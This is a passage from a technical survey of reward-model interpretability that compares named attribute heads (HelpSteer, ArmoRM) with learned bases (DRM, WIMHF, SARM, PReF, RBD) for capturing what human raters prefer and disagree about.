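Liu and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to separate correctness from other factors. The overlap alone supports only the narrower conclusion that the head often can't recognise a correct answer in these fields. It doesn't show that length raises the correctness score. The head could also be expected to struggle with code. The HelpSteer2 team had tried to remove prompts containing code because their annotators lacked the expertise to judge the answers, so the head was trained on almost no correctness ratings for code.

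A high correctness reward doesn't guarantee more accurate answers. Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot with the Llama 3 70B version of their reward model, giving correctness the largest weight. Training with PPO lowered the chatbot's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.60 to 0.56. Another method, which used the same reward to choose good and bad examples, left a score of 0.63 unchanged. They suspect the score dropped under PPO because few HelpSteer2 prompts were multiple-choice questions like those in TruthfulQA. If so, the correctness head may still be sound.

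A later benchmark, *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether reward models contain information about named attributes. It freezes each reward model and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict attribute labels from the model's embeddings. It covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes, using HelpSteer's labels for those five. On the easier version, with two labels per attribute, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model listed averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No model ranked high on every attribute.

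High accuracy on one attribute doesn't show that a probe is detecting that attribute. Correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.85 in these labels, so a probe for correctness could succeed largely by detecting helpfulness. Probes on several unrelated reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and they may have done so by predicting the more common label every time.

Huo and colleagues also report correlations above 0.8 between probe accuracy on each attribute and the performance of chatbots trained with the reward models. But the ten reward models in that experiment differed only in their base model and amount of training data. More data could have improved both chatbot performance and probe accuracy on every attribute, so the correlations are weak evidence that each probe measures something distinct.

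### Testing a name by editing one attribute

A more direct test is to edit a response in one respect and see how every head's score changes. If adding sentences with no new information raises the verbosity score and leaves the correctness score unchanged, that supports both names. If it also raises the correctness score, the correctness head is partly measuring length.

One can also use the result to repair the head. Suppose padding a response raises its verbosity score by 1 and its correctness score by 0.5, while fixing a factual error raises only the correctness score. Subtracting half the verbosity score from the correctness score removes the effect of padding but keeps that of fixing the error. With more attributes, one would invert a matrix of the edits' effects, as when anchoring learned axes to labelled pairs. This assumes that the effects are roughly linear.

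The main reply to doubts about named attributes is that even if a name is wrong, people can test it and correct it. If padding changes the score of an unlabelled component, that isn't an error, because there is no stated meaning to check the score against.

The test depends on how well each edit changes one attribute alone. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to improve a response on one named attribute without changing anything else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds a check on whether such edits worked. In one example, the edits to improve accuracy, completeness, clarity and format pass the check, but the edit to improve conciseness fails. Some attributes are also hard to change separately even in principle. For example, making an answer more complete usually makes it longer.

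### The same name from two language models

Researchers can also name directions in an embedding space without using any ratings. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one concept, such as confidence. They then subtracted the average embedding of the responses low in that concept from the average embedding of those high in it. The resulting direction is meant to represent the concept.

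They made eleven such directions and measured their effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set really contains. To compute it, one takes the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the table of directions and divides each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂, …. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The eleven concepts had an effective rank of 3.48, so they produced closer to three or four separate directions than eleven. Two directions at right angles have an effective rank of 2, but two of the concepts, safety and values, had a cosine of 0.98 and an effective rank of only 1.36. Five concepts related to quality had a combined effective rank of 1.54. Replacing most of the quality concepts with stylistic ones gave a set of twelve with an effective rank of 5.19.

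They also generated six of the concepts a second time with a different language model, using identical instructions. The directions from the two models had these cosines:

| Concept | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
| Repetition | −0.248 |

The mean cosine between the directions from the two models' examples is 0.667, or 0.849 when the repetition attribute is excluded. Sampling noise doesn't explain the difference between the models' directions, because directions from two halves of the same model's examples had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99. For repetition, the two models' directions had opposite signs, even though both sets of examples looked correct when the team read them. Subtracting averages captures everything that differs between the high and low examples, so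 one model's repetitive responses may also have been longer or less fluent than the other's.

These directions are not heads trained on human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that HelpSteer's attributes would change in the same way. It is more relevant to PrefPalette, whose attribute models were trained on a language model's rewrites, and to any test that relies on edited responses.

A low cosine can exaggerate the disagreement between these two directions, as it can for the directions fitted to two halves of the annotators. Even directions with a negative cosine can give positively correlated scores. Scoring the same real responses with both repetition directions would show whether they rank the responses differently.

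Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which language model wrote the examples, or averaging the directions from several models. Averaging seems reasonable for creativity, where the two models' examples give nearly the same direction. For repetition, the average would have a cosine of only 0.61 with each original direction. It would be better to read the examples, decide whether "repetition" should mean repeated words, repeated ideas or deliberate emphasis, and write new ones that fit.

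## Can learned factors be given names afterwards?

Someone has to name a learned component before the name can be tested. The usual method is to sort responses by their score on the component, read the highest and lowest scoring ones, and write down how the two groups differ.

### Naming an axis by its extremes

Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to name directions in PReF's learned factors. They scored every response in their simulated dataset on PReF's components, which can rotate freely, and ran PCA on those scores to get the axes to name. For each axis, they showed GPT-4 the few highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses and asked what property best separated the two groups. A second prompt shortened each answer to a phrase, such as "Informal vs. Formal" or "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Both phrases match attributes that the team had used to generate the data.

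This is close to the easiest case for labelling, because GPT-4o had written the responses to show the same traits that determined the simulated users' choices. Almost any direction in that space would have formal, long or funny responses at one end. The prompt also did not let GPT-4 answer that the two groups had nothing in common, so it would probably have produced a phrase for two random groups as well. The team knew which traits each response was meant to show, so they could have correlated every axis with every trait, which would be a stronger test than noticing that the names look alike.

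Naming a component from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses can also hide a mixture of attributes. Suppose a component adds humour and informality in equal parts. The top responses are casual jokes and the bottom ones are solemn and formal, so a reader might call the component "humour". But a joke in formal prose scores in the middle, as does a serious reply full of slang, so a reader who sees only the top and bottom ten responses would miss both. If humour and informality are uncorrelated and vary equally, the component's correlation with humour is only 0.71, and humour accounts for half of its variance.

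### The best of 100 heads

Luo and colleagues named the components of DRM, which they call heads, by testing them on sets of comparisons about one attribute each, such as humour. For each attribute, they looked for the head that ranked the most pairs correctly. With embeddings from the Gemma-2B reward model, head 9 got 96.4% of the humour pairs right, compared with 69.0% for a reward model trained to give a single score.

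Picking the best of 100 heads on the same pairs that supply its score invites luck. Each attribute has slightly more than 80 pairs. If a head flipped a coin for each of 80 pairs, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 80) = 0.056. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 coin-flipping heads would reach about

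0.5 + 2.5 × 0.056 = 0.64

Head 9 scores far above that, so coin-flip luck doesn't explain its result. But coin flips are too weak a benchmark, because even a random direction's results on the 80 pairs aren't independent. The preferred response in every humour pair is the funnier one, so the differences between preferred and rejected embeddings have something in common. A random direction will usually point slightly towards that common part or slightly away from it, and will then get most of the pairs right or most of them wrong.

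A simple model shows how large the effect can be. It treats each difference as the sum of a part shared by all the humour pairs and a part specific to the pair, with ρ the length of the shared part divided by the typical length of the specific part. If the specific parts are Gaussian and spread evenly over many dimensions, a random direction has an accuracy of about Φ(ρg), where g is drawn from a standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the share of that distribution below x. With ρ = 0.5, the best of 100 random directions has g ≈ 2.5 and an accuracy of Φ(1.25) = 0.89, although none of them was chosen to track humour.

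Luo and colleagues report results for weighted mixtures of 100 random directions, adapted to five examples, but not for the best single random direction. On humour, the mixtures got 90.7% right when the team drew the directions from a uniform distribution and 81.7% when they drew them from a Gaussian. The same procedure with DRM's heads got 97.5%. The PCA directions are better, but it is clearly not hard to score high on humour with this embedding.

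So the score is weak support for the name. It shows that head 9 favours something the funnier responses in this test share, which might be informality or a livelier vocabulary. Head 9 also ties for the best score on user-friendliness (79.8%), and head 12 is the best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. DRM's head weights for storytelling and humour correlate at about 0.87, so it uses nearly the same mixture of heads for both. With Gemma-2B, none of the 100 heads beat the single score on safety in RewardBench.

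Choosing the head on half of the pairs and scoring it on the other half would keep lucky selection from inflating its score. Naming head 9 after humour also requires checking that it does poorly on pairs that have nothing to do with humour. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each head by hand, since there are thousands, and suggest automating the work.

### WIMHF, step by step

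In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automate the naming and test each name on pairs that weren't used to write it. Their method, WIMHF, starts like DRM. An OpenAI embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and WIMHF subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. But the order of the two responses is random, so at this stage WIMHF doesn't use people's choices.

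A sparse autoencoder then rewrites each difference e as a few active features. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

z = KeepLargest(W_enc · e) and ê = W_dec · z

and training adjusts the two matrices to make ê as close to e as possible. W_enc produces 32 numbers, and the KeepLargest step sets all but about four of them per pair to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in embedding space, so the autoencoder describes every pair as a sum of about four directions out of 32. Like a penalty on absolute weights, the limit of four favours particular axes.

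A pair of responses might score +2 on a feature for emojis and −1 on a feature for refusals, meaning that response A has more emojis and response B is more of a refusal. Many sparse autoencoders allow only positive values. Movva and colleagues found that this restriction produced duplicates, with one feature for a concept in A and another for the same concept in B. LoRe has a similar problem because it keeps its weights positive.

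To name a feature, WIMHF samples five pairs from the top 5% of its values and prompts GPT-5 to describe what distinguishes the two responses. It does this five times with different samples to get five candidate descriptions. For each description, a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then marks which response fits it better in 300 new pairs on which the feature is active (+1, −1, or 0 for neither). The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity, and drops the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

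Only now do the choices come in. For each feature, a logistic regression predicts which response people chose:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·(difference in word count))

Including the word count keeps a feature from getting credit just because it correlates with length. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the features on which responses differ and "expressed preferences" for the features that predict choices. DRM does not distinguish between the two.

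### What it found in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets, including PRISM, Community Alignment, LMArena and HH-RLHF. LMArena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, and Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to train a helpful and harmless assistant. The table shows some of the features and the percentage-point change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has each feature.

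| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
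| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

Few research teams would have put sustainability on a list of attributes, but a learned basis can reveal it. The finding also shows that an accurate name doesn't explain a preference. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the sustainable suggestions were mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

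Preferences often differ between datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. LMArena's visitors like an informal tone, while PRISM's participants dislike it, and that dislike is the largest effect in the comparison. Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model, which will cancel out some of these preferences.

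Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so feature 5 in one is unrelated to feature 5 in another. To compare features across datasets, the team had GPT-5 mini judge 10,000 pairs from each dataset using the features' written descriptions. Once a feature has a description, one can score it on any dataset, like a HelpSteer attribute.

WIMHF also reveals little about correctness, the attribute with the largest weight in NVIDIA's reward. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as questions about mathematics or code, because they think text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct.

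### Reversing the choices against refusals

The strongest preference in LMArena was against refusals. In the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and people overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the relabeled data.

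On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points (which the paper reports as 37%). Guessing would give 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Performance on the other questions, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

This is good evidence that the feature picks out the right pairs. If the description had been wrong, reversing those choices probably wouldn't have helped with safety and might have damaged something else. But 46.2% is still poor compared with ArmoRM's 82.2% on the same questions. The autoencoder showed that refusals were the problem, but once we know that, we don't need it to find them. The team used a language model to find explicit refusals for another check, and reversing the choices in those pairs might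 have worked as well.

The experiment also overrides the preferences of the people who made the choices. That is easy to defend when they preferred instructions for a crime, but someone has to decide which preferences count as errors, and they can't decide that from a fidelity score.

### How well do the descriptions predict?

The descriptions have an average fidelity of 0.33. If all of a feature's values were the same size and favoured A and B equally often, and GPT-5 mini always picked a side, a correlation of 0.33 would mean that the description pointed to the right response about two times in three. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass the significance test, but with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass. A correlation that weak leaves 97% of the variance in the feature unexplained.

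The test also uses only pairs on which the feature is active, so it checks whether the description points to the right response but not whether the description applies only to those pairs. A feature described as "uses emojis" could pass even if it were inactive on half of the pairs that differ in emojis.

The most useful comparison for DRM is with PCA. Movva and colleagues labelled and tested the first 32 principal components of the embedding differences in the same way, and did the same for the 32 embedding dimensions with the highest variance.

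| Basis | Mean fidelity | Features that pass, out of 32 | Of those, distinct in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Highest-variance dimensions | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

Only about one in seven principal components gets a description that predicts anything. The comparison probably favors the autoencoder, because its features are zero on most pairs and are tested only on pairs where they stand out. Principal components are almost never zero, so their test includes many pairs with hardly any difference to detect. Since about four of the autoencoder's 32 features are active at a time, one could correct for this by testing each component only on the eighth of pairs where its values are largest. But this bias can't explain why PCA did worse than single embedding dimensions, which are also almost never zero. DRM takes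 its components from reward models and a chatbot, so its heads may be easier to name than these principal components.

Well-described features are of little use unless they predict choices. Movva and colleagues measure prediction by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which A won than to one in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the AUC is 0.672 for the 32 features, about 0.703 for an ordinary regression on the full embedding differences, and 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. About two-thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from the embeddings, and only one-third from reducing them to 32 features. Results vary widely by dataset, with the features achieving 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

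Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response, so the features can be checked against their explanations. In 5,000 cases, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The features clearly capture some of what people say they care about, but a third of the explanations match by chance, presumably because many feature descriptions are broad. Three outside researchers also rated 47 predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. These ratings show that the descriptions are clear, but not that they describe the features accurately.

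### Do the same features come back?

We learn little about people by naming a feature that appears in only one training run. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF from different random seeds, and matched each feature in one run to the feature in the other with the most similar description. They report that features generally have a close counterpart, and give five examples, including "asks for more details or clarification", which matches "asks clarifying questions".

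This evidence is encouraging but limited. Every feature has a nearest match, and many of HH-RLHF's features are about declining to answer, so even a wrong match can sound right. In another example, a feature about not giving guidance for wrongdoing matches a narrower one about refusing to give advice on violence or murder.

They also repeated the analysis with a different embedding model. The counterpart of a feature about withholding instructions for harmful or rude acts was then a feature about brief responses that lack detail, so using it to find unsafe data would return many short answers.

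A stronger test would ignore the descriptions and correlate the two runs' feature values on the same pairs, as one would with independent components. The paper does not report this correlation, and it examines only one dataset and two seeds.

The analyst also chooses the number of features. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features produced 24 that were distinct and passed the fidelity test, and one with 128 produced 72. Across all seven datasets, the larger autoencoders didn't predict choices any better. There is no fixed number of preferences to find, since a feature like "refuses" can always be split into several kinds of refusal.

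### SARM puts the features inside the reward model

WIMHF explains a dataset after the fact, whereas Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model, SARM, whose reward is a weighted sum of sparse features. They run 50 million passages of web text through a Llama-3 model and train an autoencoder on the model's internal state halfway through its layers, taken at the end of each sentence. They remove the second half of the language model, attach the autoencoder's encoder, and train one weight per feature on 80,000 pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

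The 8B model uses 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any response. This is again the additive form, but with far more components than ArmoRM's 19 and no attribute ratings.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the best of the twelve other models the paper compared (72.5) and well above ArmoRM (66.5), so sparse features did not make the reward model less accurate in this test. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, which shows that pretraining the features helps. But the model with random features still beat ArmoRM, so a high score is not evidence that features have meanings.

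Zhang and colleagues' feature names are much less well supported than WIMHF's. GPT-4o read passages that activated a feature, explained what they had in common, and rated the pattern's consistency from 1 to 5. It based both the explanation and the rating on the same passages, and the researchers report no test on new ones.

Some of the paper's own examples raise doubts about the labels. Feature 60427 is labeled "Ethical considerations", but one of its three printed passages is a polite offer to answer more questions. A sentence about reusable, modular code appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". One feature might respond to a broad class of helpful closing sentences, and GPT-4o would still find a theme in any three of them.

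The training method is also a problem, because Zhang and colleagues freeze the encoder while they train on choices but keep training the layers below it. The encoder's input therefore changes, and a feature that responded to one thing in web text may respond to something else in the finished model. Zhang and colleagues rightly label the features after this training, but by then the features may be less clear than they were before it.

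One experiment comes closer to testing a name. The team found the feature most associated with safer responses in RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in RewardBench 2. Rewards rose for the safe responses to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else, so the feature's link with safety carried over to new data. But the team had picked the feature for that link rather than for its label. They also plot the rewards without showing whether the model ranked more pairs correctly, and they concede that the features aren't guaranteed to match concepts people want.

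### Learned first, named second

WIMHF and SARM produce a third kind of basis. Its components are learned, as in PReF and DRM, but each one also gets a description, as in HelpSteer. The description is added after the component has been learned, so it is a hypothesis about what the component's values represent.

Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2025) generates written principles directly, without first learning a column of numbers. It shows a language model individual pairs of responses along with people's choices and asks for principles that might explain those choices. It then groups similar principles, tests how well they account for the choices, and keeps a short list. A language model scores responses by reading these principles, so a principle such as "choose the more direct answer" is both the name and the definition of its component. The name therefore can't fail to match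 the numbers, as it can in WIMHF, although the language model may still apply the principle badly.

Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from each method on five datasets. In regressions that also controlled for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted choices, against 28 of the 50 principles. With both sets in the same regression, 34 WIMHF features and 21 principles were significant. The principles tended to be general, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and did not capture LMArena's preference for unsafe responses. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, eight principles and only four WIMHF features remained significant in the joint regression.

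This comparison favours WIMHF in one respect. A language model scored the principles from their wording, whereas WIMHF apparently used the autoencoder's own values. WIMHF's descriptions have an average fidelity of 0.33, so they leave out a lot of what those values contain, and some of that may be what predicts the choices. A fairer test would have a language model score WIMHF's features from their descriptions too, and measure how much predictive power remains.

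The comparison between datasets comes close to this, because GPT-5 mini scored responses there from the descriptions alone. Many of the descriptions predicted choices, some with changes in win rate of more than 20 points. The team had chosen a dozen general features that looked interesting, so the result may not hold for the others. But at least some of the names predict choices without the numbers they came from. A developer could include those among the attributes that people rate in a future dataset like HelpSteer.

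## Which basis captures what people actually disagree about?

Neither basis can represent a disagreement about a quality it leaves out. Named attributes miss qualities that nobody listed, and learned factors miss qualities that the recorded choices don't reveal.

### What a missing attribute does to the weights

Suppose Ben also cares about warmth, with a weight of 0.5, and response A is 4 points warmer than B. Warmth adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to his earlier difference of −1.5, for a total of +0.5, so he chooses A with probability 0.62. A model with the right weights for correctness and brevity but no warmth score still predicts a probability of 0.18.

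In practice, an algorithm would fit Ben's weights to his choices, and the fit would partly make up for the missing attribute. Suppose that in the pairs he judges, each extra point of correctness comes with 0.6 extra points of warmth on average, while brevity is unrelated to both. A linear fit of his reward then gives correctness a weight of

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

The extra 0.3 reflects his liking for warmth. The higher weight improves the predictions on average, but not for unusual pairs. Here A is one point more correct than B, so the higher weight in effect adds credit for A being 0.6 points warmer, when B is actually 4 points warmer. With the actual gap, the predicted difference is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which gives A a probability of only 0.23.

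Fitting choices instead of rewards distorts the weights further by shrinking them all. The part of warmth that correctness doesn't predict looks like extra noise in Ben's choices, and the Bradley–Terry model fits noisier choices with smaller weights. If that part of his reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the weights shrink by about 15%, to 0.68 for correctness and 0.85 for brevity.

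The missing attribute also distorts comparisons between people. Suppose Cara has the same weights as Ana for correctness and brevity, but likes warmth as much as Ben does. A linear fit gives Ana a correctness weight of 2 and Cara 2.3, so they appear to disagree about correctness. If another chatbot's answers are 0.6 points less warm for each extra point of correctness, Cara's fitted weight becomes 1.7 and the apparent disagreement reverses.

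### When can a learned basis find warmth?

A learned basis can include warmth only if the two responses in a pair differ in it and enough raters care about it.

For a method that starts from an SVD of a table of choices, as PReF does, the theory of random matrices gives a rough idea of how many raters are enough. Suppose every pair differs in warmth, a share f of the raters care about it, and all other choices are coin flips. The SVD can detect warmth only if

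f · a² · p · √(N · M) > 1

Here N is the number of raters, M is the number of pairs, and p is the share of the table that the raters filled in. The strength of the preference, a, runs from 0 for raters who ignore warmth to 1 for those who always choose the warmer response.

Suppose there are 1,000 raters and 100 pairs, and raters who care about warmth choose the warmer response 62.5% of the time (a = 0.25). If everyone judges every pair, about 5% of the raters need to care about warmth. If each person judges only 10 of the pairs, about half need to. Methods that compute scores from the response text can combine evidence from different pairs, so they may need fewer such raters.

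### What the responses allow people to disagree about

Community Alignment found that independently sampled responses seldom include one that leans towards traditional values. When a set lacks such a response, people's choices from it can't show who would have wanted one, whether the basis is named attributes or learned latent factors.

Movva and colleagues show that the features found in a preference dataset depend heavily on how its responses were generated. Annotators in both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values, but WIMHF found very different features in the two datasets. PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 language models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and its features concern content,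 such as whether a response discusses social justice or offers practical steps instead of advice about mindset.

A basis learned from PRISM is more likely to capture disagreement about refusals, and one learned from Community Alignment disagreement about content. WIMHF finds its features before using anyone's choices, so a research team could check whether its responses vary in the right ways before paying annotators. A team using named attributes could instead compare how paired responses score on each attribute.

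### Six factors, but from simulated raters

It may be possible to learn from the data how many components people's disagreements require. When Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of components in PReF on PRISM's prompts, using 40 answers from each new user, going beyond six helped little. The singular values of the training data, which measure how much each layer of the SVD contributes, levelled off at about the same point. The researchers suggest that developers could choose the number of components by finding where these values level off.

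This doesn't mean that people disagree in six ways. GPT-4o simulated the raters from survey profiles, so the singular values describe how GPT-4o varied its answers across profiles. One of the six components may also represent what the raters had in common, because the SVD starts from their raw choices. Having only 40 answers per user also limits how many weights an algorithm can estimate well, so more data might make further components useful.

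### Removing the personal weights

Eldagla and colleagues test whether personal weights help to predict the choices of real raters. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The shared part of Ana and Ben's original weights on correctness and brevity is their average, (1.25, 0.75). Ana's personal part is (0.75, −0.25) and Ben's is (−0.75, 0.25). On the original pair, where A minus B is (1, −2), the shared weights give 1.25 − 1.5 = −0.25, so the model predicts that both choose B. Adding Ana's personal part brings her difference back to +1. If real people disagree as Ana and Ben do, setting every personal part δ_u to zero should make the predictions worse.

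RBD learns the components and both sets of weights together, and it penalizes the size of the shared and personal parts separately. Like PReF, it allows negative weights.

The team applied RBD to 200 Community Alignment annotators who had made at least 50 usable English comparisons each, with a median of 225. They used embeddings from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and tried between 1 and 20 components. RBD predicted about 67% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 64% for the existing reward model. Setting all the personal weights to zero changed the accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Practically all of RBD's improvement therefore came from the shared weights. (The paper reports the same negative sign for removing the personal weights and for their contribution, but either way the effect is indistinguishable from zero.)

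The personal weights also failed to help when the team removed the penalty on them, and when they looked only at the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons. In another test, they learned the components and shared weights from 140 annotators, then fitted only personal weights for the other 60:

| Comparisons from each new annotator | Accuracy with shared weights only (%) | Accuracy with personal weights added (%) | Difference (points) |
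|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

PReF's simulated users benefited from personal weights after only five answers, but for these real annotators, assuming that a new person had average preferences worked at least as well as trying to learn that person's own. On PRISM, a reward fitted to one participant predicted that participant's choices no better than a reward fitted to someone else.

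### Could RBD have missed real differences?

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether RBD can find personal differences that they had built into the data. They created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different mixtures of ten concepts and all judged responses from the same pool. On one split of the data, a single shared reward predicted 52.2% of held-out choices, while rewards fitted to each user predicted 91.1%. They also added a preference to PRISM's real embeddings, with half the participants liking a certain quality and half disliking it. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with only 15 comparisons per participant.

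These tests show that RBD can detect strong disagreements. But the artificial users followed a rule without noise, and the team left out pairs that a user found nearly equal. In the PRISM test, the weakest planted preference they report was half as large as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. Real people's disagreements, such as those about humour, could be much weaker. Even in these tests, RBD matched only about half of the artificial users to their own planted preferences.

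Accuracy is also a blunt measure of disagreement. Personal weights change it only when they reverse which response has the higher reward, which mostly happens in close calls, where people's choices are noisy anyway. A rough calculation shows how small the gain can be. If the shared part of the reward difference, the personal part and the noise are independent and follow bell curves, the accuracy is

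½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted difference and the actual difference plus noise. An accuracy of 67% from the shared part implies that ρ = 0.51. If the personal part has a standard deviation 30% as large as the shared part's, knowing everyone's personal weights exactly would raise ρ to 0.53 and the accuracy to 67.8%. Weights estimated from a few hundred noisy choices would gain less than that.

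RBD's result is therefore good evidence against large personal differences that its components can express, but only weak evidence against modest ones. Eldagla and colleagues likewise say the result is about what RBD can recover from these embeddings and data, and doesn't show that individual preferences are absent. They used only two datasets and took the embeddings from one reward model.

The difference between the datasets was much easier to detect. On a single split of Community Alignment, the shared reward learned from that dataset predicted 70.5% of held-out choices, the existing reward model predicted 63.6%, and the shared reward learned from PRISM predicted 59.8%. But the datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their annotators, so this gap doesn't show that the two groups want different things.

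### A formatting flaw in LoRe's data

LoRe's results on PRISM had looked like strong evidence for personal weights. Bose and colleagues reported that it predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a single shared reward and 58.0% for the existing reward model.

Eldagla and colleagues found a flaw in the code released with that paper. It stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could use the brackets to identify the rejected response, in the held-out data as well as the training data. Accuracy was about 98% with this flaw, but fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model, when they formatted both responses the same way.

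Bose and colleagues published a different figure from the 98%, so the flaw may have affected their experiment differently. According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that a preprocessing bug affected the published numbers. This account is secondhand and includes no corrected values from the LoRe team. Still, the 71.0% is not reliable evidence that personal weights help.

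The flaw also shows a risk of learning components from choices. Every component of LoRe's basis converged on the direction in embedding space that represented the stray formatting. A named basis would have been less vulnerable because nobody would choose brackets as an attribute, although the brackets might still have affected scores for attributes like coherence.

The correction, as Eldagla and colleagues describe it, doesn't cover LoRe's smaller lead over a shared reward on workers' comparisons of summaries. That lead is still some evidence for personal weights in real people. But Bose and colleagues don't report how LoRe performs when every worker gets the average weights, so some of the lead may come from LoRe learning a better shared reward.

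How a method limits overfitting can matter more than whether it personalises. On Community Alignment with the corrected code, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, while RBD predicted 72.5% and 67%. One personalised method can therefore clearly beat another even if neither has learned anything useful about individuals.

### A disagreement about lists

Movva and colleagues did find a personal difference that helps to predict choices in Community Alignment. They began by measuring how much annotators differ on each WIMHF feature. For feature j and annotator a, the model is

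P(A chosen) = σ(α + β_(j,a) · z_j + γ · (difference in length))

Here z_j measures how much more of the feature response A has than B. The annotators' coefficients β_(j,a) follow a bell curve with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. A large τ_j means annotators disagree about the feature. To estimate τ_j, the team fitted a separate regression for each annotator and then combined the results, allowing for the noise in each.

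The table lists the five features with the largest τ and, in the last row, the one with the smallest. The last column gives the share of annotators whose coefficient would have the opposite sign to the average, calculated from the rounded mean and standard deviation.

| Feature | Mean effect β | Spread τ | Opposite sign to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative prose instead of an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
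| Unstructured prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critiques | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Movva and colleagues report 18% for prose, which they estimated from the fitted bell curve rather than by counting annotators who consistently chose prose. The share alone can mislead. In the last row, for example, annotators are split about discussion of food, but hardly any of them care much about it.

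The differences seem to be more than noise. When the team split the annotators in half and estimated τ for each feature in each half, the two rankings of the features had a correlation of 0.77. The preference for prose also varied with age, education and gender, and the preference for cultural or spiritual reflections varied with political views.

None of the five attributes in HelpSteer or the four in UltraFeedback distinguishes prose from lists. A model built on either set would miss the feature that these annotators disagreed about most, unless that feature happened to correlate with an attribute like coherence. This is the clearest case here of a learned basis revealing a disagreement that the named attributes left out.

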